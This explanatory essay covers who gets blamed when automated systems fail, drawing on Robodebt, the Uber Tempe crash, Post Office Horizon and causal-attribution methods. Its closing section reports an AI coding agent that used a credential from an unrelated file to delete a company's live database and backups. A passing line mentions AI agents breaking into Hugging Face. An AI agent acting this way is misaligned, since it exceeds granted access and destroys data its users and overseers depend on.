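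The NACC accepted Morrison's evidence that he hadn't seen any conflict between the two documents. Departments often changed their positions while drafting a proposal, and ministers relied on the department heads who signed the final version. This proposal was one of 51 in the budget submission. No other department objected, including the finance department, which must have understood where the savings would come from.

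The two commissions also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had dropped averaging. This should have alarmed a minister who knew the plan relied on it. The NACC thought Wilson would have passed the question to her staff, and that Morrison would have received the reassuring answer that DSS now understood the law better. That assumes Wilson would have checked with her staff. By the NACC's own account, she believed at the time that averaging was no longer part of the plan, so she might well have given the answer Holmes expected.

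The NACC makes a stronger case that Morrison was honest than that he was careful. No direct evidence shows that he knew the document was misleading, and officials who testified to the NACC said he had never told them that he wanted to avoid legislation. But the NACC's account of how busy ministers handled such documents rests largely on Morrison's own testimony. Even a busy minister can be at fault for failing to notice a reversal on whether a billion-dollar measure is legal.

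Morrison welcomed the result and argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the findings also showed he had told the truth when he said averaging was a long-standing practice. Holmes had rejected as untrue his evidence that he was told so at the time. The NACC found that a more limited practice had existed, which makes his evidence more plausible, but said it didn't need to decide whether anyone had told him about it.

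He also said the scheme's implementation began after he left the portfolio. The Robodebt Royal Commission dates the first pilot to April 2015, when he was still the minister. He was also prime minister for the scheme's last 15 months.

### What happened to the officials

The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 people for breaches of the public service's code of conduct. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the code 97 times in total. It named only two, former DHS heads Campbell (12 breaches) and Leon (13). Leon responded that she had moved as quickly as she could to end the scheme. Some of those still employed received reprimands, fines or demotions, but the commission couldn't punish people who had left, including Campbell.

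Campbell's breaches of the code don't conflict with the NACC's finding that she wasn't corrupt. An official can breach the code by failing to act with care, but the corruption allegations against her were about deliberate deception.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate any of the six. Its *Operation Myrtleford additional information* recounts that it announced in June 2024 that the Royal Commission had already examined the matter exhaustively and new evidence was unlikely. After complaints from the public, the official who oversees the NACC found that its commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six and hadn't withdrawn far enough from the decision. The legal term for this was "officer misconduct", which here meant a mistake of law or fact, not dishonesty.

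Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision not to investigate, and an investigation began in April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days. Its original prediction proved wrong, because Withnell now testified that he had written the misleading changes and had always known the plan involved averaging.

Those answers helped to establish misconduct, but the law that created the National Anti-Corruption Commission bars prosecutors from using a witness's testimony to it against that witness in a criminal trial. The commission concluded that without the admissions there would be reasonable doubt about both Withnell and Wilson, so it referred neither to prosecutors. The same protection may be one reason they were willing to say so much.

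Nobody had faced criminal charges when the government released the sealed chapter, the day after the NACC published its report. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was complete, Canberra Daily reported.

### Compensation

The government settled a class action in 2020 and agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By the time Murphy approved the settlement, it had repaid $751 million, according to Information Age's *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation*. It had also forgiven $268 million that people hadn't yet paid and dropped claims to another $744 million in partly repaid debts. It paid a further $112 million in compensation, without admitting liability.

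Evidence from the Royal Commission led the victims' lawyers to reopen the case, this time alleging that officials had knowingly abused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval. The size of that offer suggests how much the Royal Commission's evidence about what individuals knew was worth, even though it led to no prosecutions.

The scheme was supposed to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its cost to the government at $565 million, and the information-systems researcher Roger Clarke estimates a net cost of about $3 billion.

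### Did the politicians escape?

The government took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". *The case for abolishing the NACC* (Quiggin, 2026) argues that the anti-corruption law, as the NACC interprets it, gives the commission little or no power over politicians and senior officials. John Quiggin, an economist, made this argument in September 2026 to a parliamentary committee examining the NACC's performance.

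The objection is weak against the Royal Commission, which examined ministers in public and criticised them by name, but much stronger against what followed. The public service code doesn't apply to ministers, so only officials could receive formal findings for carelessness. The NACC could make findings only about corruption. It accepted that ministers answer to Cabinet for their departments' failures even when they aren't personally at fault, but treated this as a political duty. Enforcing that duty is up to parliament and voters, and Morrison's government had lost office in May 2022, before the Royal Commission began.

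Others could fairly complain that the process was too harsh. Four of the six people in the table waited more than two and a half years for the NACC to clear them, and then the government published the allegations anyway. The two commissions applied different tests, so the NACC's findings don't prove that the Royal Commission was wrong about what those people did. Still, Holmes had accused some of them of dishonesty in strong terms, and a second, lengthy inquiry with more evidence did not find them corrupt.

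The most serious problem of fairness concerns Malisa Golightly, who wasn't among the six. She was a deputy secretary at DHS who supervised the scheme, and she died in 2021, before the Royal Commission began. The NACC found that she had put unreasonable pressure on her staff. It also had to decide who had told the consultants PwC to withhold a nearly finished report that DHS had paid them to write about the scheme. No document recorded the instruction. The NACC concluded that it probably came from Golightly, without Campbell's involvement, partly because Campbell had denied under oath that she had any role and nobody had contradicted her. The conclusion may well be right, as Golightly managed the contract and had tried to influence PwC's findings, but Golightly was also the person best placed to contradict Campbell, and she had died before she could respond.

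### New rules for automated decisions

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. One was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, people would have a clear way to challenge a decision, departments would explain the process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The other was that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for both technical faults and fairness.

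In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*. That count appears to omit the only unnumbered recommendation, which would have ended automatic secrecy for Cabinet documents. The government promised to pursue the recommended legal framework for automation and to consider the recommended auditing body.

Progress on both has been slow. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed, and described newer systems in which a reviewer who disagrees with a decision can only send the case back for the system to decide again. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) also called for stronger regulation. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the former tribunal member,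 says he thinks the wider reforms offer individuals better protection but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

The government has done more about how officials advise Cabinet and respond to the Ombudsman. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the NACC that it had implemented the main recommendations on both. Departments must now state whether a budget proposal needs a change in the law, and attach any legal advice they have on that point. Had this rule applied then, Cabinet ministers should have seen the 2014 advice. But as worded, the recommendations don't require a department to seek legal advice, so one that never consults a lawyer would have nothing to attach. The NACC thought a compulsory written opinion from an independent lawyer would be the most effective protection.

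Publishing the rules of automated systems might also have exposed Robodebt early. Its flaw lay in five simple steps, and a welfare adviser who could read them could have found the flaw by applying them to one client who had worked for only half the year.

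## How do investigations end up blaming the wrong party?

An investigation can blame a person for a failure they had little power to prevent, or blame a machine for decisions that people made. Either error can be convenient for a company whose system has failed, which may prefer to talk about the operator or, if no operator was involved, the software.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took her term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to shield the people inside from the full force. She uses it for cases where a person with limited control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

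Investigations can blame the wrong party without anyone planning it. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for rare failures, which people do badly because they lose track of a system they aren't actively controlling. When the system fails, that person is the last one who could have stepped in.

Official standards can also leave the human operator as the only party to blame. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, quote Elish on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She argued that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the only remaining explanation was that the pilot had failed.

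### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel of the Volvo to take over if Uber's experimental driving system failed.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system switched its label for her several times between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", so it couldn't predict her path, and Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 330 feet in 5.6 seconds but only about 70 feet in 1.2, which is too short a distance to stop. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were inactive while Uber's system was driving,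 according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*.

Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. In November 2019 the NTSB said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company's role. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't made safety its top priority.

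A critic at Visual Expert was surprised that the board attributed the "probable cause" to Vasquez after accepting so much evidence against Uber. The objection is a good one. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but working emergency brakes might have too, as might software that expected pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. The but-for test gives no reason to rank one of these above the others. Indonesia's investigators avoided the problem after the Lion Air crash by listing nine factors without ranking them.

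The criminal case narrowed the blame further. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB reached its findings, Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, announced in a short letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She didn't explain why. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on a second phone. If her job required her to read messages while on the road, Uber would share the fault. No jury had to decide between the two accounts, because Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

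### Post Office Horizon

Vasquez had done something wrong, but in the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted hundreds of people, many of them for crimes that had never happened.

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Suppose a fault made Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice. The accounts would show £2,000 more than the branch had in cash. The extra money had never existed, so no search could find it. The Post Office treated such gaps as the sub-postmaster's debt, and often as evidence of theft. Some sub-postmasters signed off accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting.

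Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon system, according to the Law Gazette. One was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010, but the jury found her guilty of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. By then a High Court judge had found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

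The Horizon case is an extreme moral crumple zone because the faulty system also supplied the evidence. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could compare the false sensor reading with the reading from the sensor on the other side of the aircraft. A sub-postmaster had only Horizon's figures, and anyone who trusted them would conclude that money was missing and that the person in charge of it had probably taken it.

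### The presumption that the computer is right

English law made that conclusion easier to reach. Section 69 of a 1984 act had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before a court could admit its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, as the Post Office had wanted. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it isn't.

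A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed to do so usually belongs to the prosecutor or the software supplier. A defendant who doesn't know which faults the supplier has logged can't easily ask for the right records.

A rule that makes prosecutors prove a computer's reliability encourages them to look for faults before trial, which the presumption discourages. The ministry has argued that the presumption wasn't the real problem, attributing the Post Office convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. An honest prosecutor would have disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults even under the presumption. The old rule didn't guarantee that faults would be found either, since courts had let prosecutors satisfy it with testimony from a witness who knew only how the computer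 was used.

Ministers also feared delay, because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. An amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords would have addressed much of this concern. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the amendment would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. An undisputed text message, for example, would have been admitted without further proof.

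She withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said he understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He also read out parts of a letter from the minister describing stricter systems abroad. German courts, for example, can rely on a computer system's output only if the computer system has met formal test protocols. He complained that the government's plan left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

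Progress on the rules has also been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, aimed at making lawyers comply with existing conditions. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the relevant part, on hearsay evidence.

The Post Office is still defending convictions that relied on Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the government had agreed to compensate the people affected, yet the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. In June, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

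### When the machine takes the blame

The opposite error has a philosophical argument behind it. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A manufacturer can predict what an ordinary machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual controls it. But a machine that learns changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory, until neither can predict it. If it then does harm, blaming either of them would be unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

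The argument for a responsibility gap, in which nobody is morally to blame for what an unpredictable machine does, is much stronger for a single surprising act than for the decision to release the machine. An engineer who knows that a system is unpredictable can limit what it can access. Someone who gives such a system access to a live database may be at fault for doing so, even if nobody could have foreseen the exact command that wiped the data. A company can also be legally liable without being morally to blame.

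Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles and answer for them. Anyone who explains a failure by the system's autonomy may shift from the first meaning to the second and stop asking who set the permissions. The same concern underlies the dispute over whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But Medsker and Virmani go too far when they treat everything a system does as the product of human choices, because a system may do something nobody imagined.

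Some organisations use this confusion to their advantage. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) described how a person or company can obscure its responsibility for an outcome by handing the task to an automated process and presenting that process as neutral or reliable. They called this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. A bank does this when it tells rejected loan applicants that "the computer decided". Using an algorithm isn't enough to qualify, so a bank that rejects loans by formula and defends the formula as its own policy isn't laundering its agency.

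Air Canada provided an unusually clear example. Its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him a refund. When Moffatt went to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$800.

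Delegation can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so that lying earned more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal didn't require them to tell the machine to lie, so an investigator who looked only for an explicit instruction to cheat would have found no evidence against them.

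### Whom do people blame in experiments?

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame for crashes. Participants read about hypothetical cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was driving and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers warned that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation.

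*Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people judged mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. People seem to have blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that are harder for a machine than for a person.

The two results are compatible if people hold a machine to a high standard when it drives alone, but focus on the human when there is one who should have stepped in. In that case, putting a safety driver in a car would shift blame from the company to the driver.

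A more recent experiment suggests that an AI system can increase the blame a person receives even when the system works. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, so the AI's error gave the radiologist little protection.

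In all three experiments, ordinary people rather than investigators judged short written scenarios. The results are therefore a better guide to how juries and the public assign blame than to how a safety board does after months on a case.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators always know that the harm happened, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested its effect on judgments of fault in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Another group saw the same evidence but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

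A better defence is to look for evidence from before the accident, such as Knight Capital's earlier, smaller loss.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was partly luck. Experts show it too. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

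An Uber safety driver in Tempe who looked at a phone on an empty road took much the same risk as Vasquez, whose test car killed a pedestrian. Anyone judging her fault, or Uber's, should ask how the company had treated phone use at the wheel when no crash followed. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely checked the footage.

### When the operator really is at fault

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI providers are repeating the old pattern of pushing difficult decisions onto users and then blaming them for the result. They describe a hospital that gives its staff a medical chatbot and makes a nurse responsible for catching its mistakes. If the chatbot recommends drugs dangerous for the patient, the nurse is blamed for missing it. They also point to providers that disclaim responsibility for harm once customers are using their models.

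The concern is reasonable, because a company can add a "human in the loop" very cheaply, and Awad's experiment suggests that the human will then draw blame away from the machine. But the argument relies heavily on the Tempe crash, and Kroll and colleagues don't mention the driver's phone, the most awkward fact about that case. They write instead that in-car footage revealed "gaps in the safety driver's capacity to control the vehicle". They also apply the term "moral crumple zone" to Vasquez, the driver, "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". Elish's definition required that the operator had limited control. Without that condition, the term covers both scapegoats and people who could have prevented the harm and didn't try.

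Vasquez had a working brake pedal and steering wheel. She knew that the car was experimental and that her job was to watch the road, and Uber's rules banned phone use while driving. She was distracted for much of the trip, so her conduct can't be excused as a brief lapse that any bored person might have. If operators faced no consequences for conduct like this, other road users would lose a safeguard that no employer can fully replace with better design.

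Uber still bears its full share of the blame. The company knew that people are bad at monitoring automation, and in late 2017 it cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. A second driver might have told Vasquez to put the phone down.

Whether the nurse is at fault depends on the circumstances. A nurse who overrides a clear allergy warning because the chatbot sounded confident is probably at fault, much as Vasquez was. A nurse who has a minute for each patient and no way to see what the chatbot based its advice on is closer to the 737 MAX pilots, and the hospital that set up the job bears more of the responsibility.

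## How can causes be traced and weighed without stopping at the last person or the last line of code?

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point largely determines who is blamed. After the death in Tempe, an investigator who stopped at Rafaela Vasquez's phone use would blame her. One who went further back would reach Uber's decision to put one safety driver in each car instead of two, and then the pressures on Uber's managers and the state officials who let the company test on public roads. Investigators may stop because the evidence runs out, because their mandate ends, or because they have found something they know how to fix.

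The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that anyone formally analysing an event first chooses a set of variables and the rules that connect them. A factor with no variable cannot be identified as a cause, so if a model of one man's lung cancer leaves out smoking, nobody can conclude from it that smoking was to blame. Halpern doesn't think there is a single right model, and he considers this a strength because people then have to argue openly about which model describes the event better. This is a good reason for an inquiry to publish the factors it considered and explain where it stopped.

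Courts sometimes trace causes back no further than a deliberate act. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses an example from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man throws a lit cigarette into bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is dying, another man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that only the second man caused the forest fire. For Chockler and Halpern, the first man is also a cause if the second poured the oil only because he saw a fire. A company whose AI agent does something destructive might try to treat the agent like the second man, as the only cause. California's ban on the autonomy defence prevents that in the state's courts, but an internal review can still stop at the agent.

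### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) makes investigators look behind the last human act. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for military aviation, and it sorts causal factors into 19 categories on four levels. The motoring research charity behind the RAC Foundation's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* uses the Tempe crash to demonstrate it. An analysis based on the facts in the previous section might go like this:

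1. **Unsafe acts.** These are errors or violations by the person at the controls. Vasquez's phone use was a violation, because Uber had banned it. HFACS separates exceptional violations from routine ones, which supervisors tolerate, so the analyst has to find out how common phone use was among Uber's drivers.
2. **Preconditions for unsafe acts.** Vasquez was alone on a monotonous job, supervising a system that usually drove without help.
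3. **Unsafe supervision.** Uber had cameras in the cars but rarely checked the footage.
4. **Organisational influences.** Uber assessed the risks poorly and had cut the number of drivers in each car.

The order is useful because an analyst who has filled in only the first level can see that the other three are empty. But HFACS starts with a person's mistake and works upwards through that person's employer. Software that couldn't predict a pedestrian's path appears only as part of the driver's surroundings, under "technological environment". The original version also has no level for regulators or outside suppliers. Classifying a factor doesn't establish that it made a difference, so each one still needs a but-for test.

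### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Her model of accidents is called STAMP, and CAST is the method for investigating them with it. A controller can be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. Each one gives instructions, receives feedback, and acts on its picture of what is happening. A CAST analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Define the loss and the limits that should have prevented it, such as a rule that a test car must never drive towards a person.
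2. Draw the control structure. Uber's managers controlled drivers through rules and got feedback from cameras. The driver controlled the car through the pedals and wheel, and got feedback by watching the road.
3. For each control, find out how it failed and why the people relying on it thought it was adequate.
4. Look for problems that cross several controls, such as poor communication or gradual changes that weakened the whole structure.
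5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The third step looks for the causes of what is labelled "human error". On the 737 MAX, the pilots were a control on MCAS. Boeing thought they were an adequate one because of FAA guidance and incomplete simulator tests, and those reasons show what needed fixing. Analysts examine software the same way they examine people, so they can also ask what information MCAS lacked.

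CAST is much weaker at judging conduct. Its analysts assume that most people did what seemed sensible at the time, and a determined analyst can make almost any decision look sensible from the decision-maker's point of view. In the Robodebt case, a CAST analyst would note that Cabinet had received false information about averaging, and would look for the timetable and pressures that led to it. Establishing whether Mark Withnell had lied to his colleagues would need a different kind of inquiry. CAST also has no natural stopping point, because each controller has another above it, up to the legislature.

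### Do analysts using these methods agree?

A method offers little protection against bias if two competent analysts can use it on the same accident and blame different things. Tests of whether analysts agree have had mixed results so far.

HFACS does fairly well in a review by its creators. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, found 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 with reliability data, and most reported acceptable agreement. But an overall figure can hide poor agreement on particular categories, and the tests can be easier than a real investigation. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 trained safety professionals 95 causal factors to classify. Somebody else had already extracted those factors from accident reports, so the test measured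 agreement on labels but couldn't show whether two people starting from the same evidence would find the same factors.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton compared CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet, two other methods that map causes across a whole system. Thirty expert analysts did 180 hours of work for the comparison. Agreement between analysts was only weak to moderate for all three methods, although significantly higher for CAST. In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme checked results from the same three methods against a reference analysis by experts and concluded that none was satisfactorily valid.

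Despite these results, the methods can still help, because an analyst who has to fill in every level, or explain every control, will probably notice things that an unstructured inquiry would miss. But a company that commissions one such analysis of its own accident has one analyst's opinion, and a second team working separately might well produce a different list. Similarly, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several classification schemes because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

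### Degree of responsibility

HFACS and CAST produce a list of causes without weighing them. Chockler and Halpern proposed a number for each cause, its degree of responsibility:

**1/(k + 1)**

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on this factor. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one voter's switch could change the result. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1.

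This definition covers duplicate causes, which the but-for test misses. If two traders each sell enough futures to crash a market alone, one change (removing the other trader) makes each trader decisive, so each scores 1/2.

That 1/2 does not set a wrongdoer's share of the damages. Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard principle of American injury law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the harm. If one of the two can't pay, the victim may be able to recover the full amount from the other.

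The score can also make bad software look better. In the misread invoice example from the first section, ignoring the manager's check, a single bug and the clerk's click are both decisive, so each scores 1. If the program had two bugs, either of which would have produced the €48,000 figure, each bug would score 1/2 and the clerk would still score 1. The software company would have sold a worse product, but its bugs would look less responsible than the clerk.

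### Four conditions at Knight Capital

Knight's near-bankruptcy required at least four things: the leftover Power Peg code, the reused flag, the missed server and the lack of an automatic stop. Without any one of these four, the firm would have lost little or nothing. Each was therefore decisive, so *k* is 0 and the score is 1 for all four.

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving causes different weights, but this wouldn't help here. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and that weighting by pounds would put more responsibility on the first. By their own definition, however, both should score 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. Their weighted formula also gives both people 1. It would give them different scores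 only if either load could have collapsed the porch by itself.

With the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, the shares always add up to 1. It was originally used to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). In the Knight case, the four conditions can be added one at a time in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. The loss occurs only once all four are present, so the condition added last gets the whole loss. Each condition comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, so its share is 6/24, or 1/4.

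| Condition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover code | 1 | 1/4 |
| Reused flag | 1 | 1/4 |
| Missed server | 1 | 1/4 |
| No automatic stop | 1 | 1/4 |

Giving each of the four conditions a score of 1/4 instead of 1 still leaves them tied, and the 1/4 comes from the length of the list. The result now depends on how the analyst counts conditions, just as it depended before on where the analyst stopped tracing them. Knight lacked both a firm-wide limit and a check on orders leaving the router, and either would probably have stopped the flood of orders early. If an analyst lists them separately, there are five conditions and each gets 1/5, so the share for missing controls rises from 1/4 to 2/5 although nothing about the accident has changed.

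*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that Chockler and Halpern designed their score to be comparable across models, whereas a Shapley value compares each participant only with the others in the same model. One attractive property of the Shapley value, described in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that an agent that contributes nothing to an outcome always gets zero. But it has the same problem with the misread invoice. With one bug, the software and the clerk get 1/2 each. With two, the clerk's share rises to 2/3 and the bugs get 1/6 each, so the software's total falls to 1/3.

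### What has to come from outside the causal analysis

An investigator cannot use either number to rank causes that were all necessary. Ranking them requires knowing who could have changed each factor, what those people had reason to expect, and how much a precaution would have cost.

What each person could control comes first, because it makes no sense to blame people for something they couldn't change. The technician at Knight could have copied the code to the eighth server but couldn't have added a loss limit to the router.

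Chockler and Halpern offer a second measure, the degree of blame, to account for foreseeability. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility a person might have, weighted by how likely each seemed to that person before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each thought there was a one in ten chance that their own rifle was live, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

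The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is zero given what the doctor believed at the time, but high given what the doctor should have known, if the danger was well documented. It is also likely to be above zero given what the doctor believes after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs. What the doctor should have known is usually the right basis for judging fault, and using beliefs formed after the death builds in hindsight bias.

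The cost of prevention is the easiest of the three to express in money. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If Knight's managers had estimated the yearly chance of a $460 million loss at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would still have been $460,000 a year, far more than the cost of having a second technician check eight servers.

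These criteria help rank the causes. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have taken little work, but hardly anyone could have foreseen what it would do nine years later. The technician had little reason to think that one missed server could ruin the firm. The firm's managers had the October 2011 loss as a warning, so the case against them is the strongest. Another investigator could judge the evidence differently and dispute this ranking, but the dispute would at least be about what people could have foreseen and how easily they could have prevented it.

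### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. A token is a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and PocketOS had created this one to manage web domains. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live data in nine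 seconds and seemed to have deleted the backups too.

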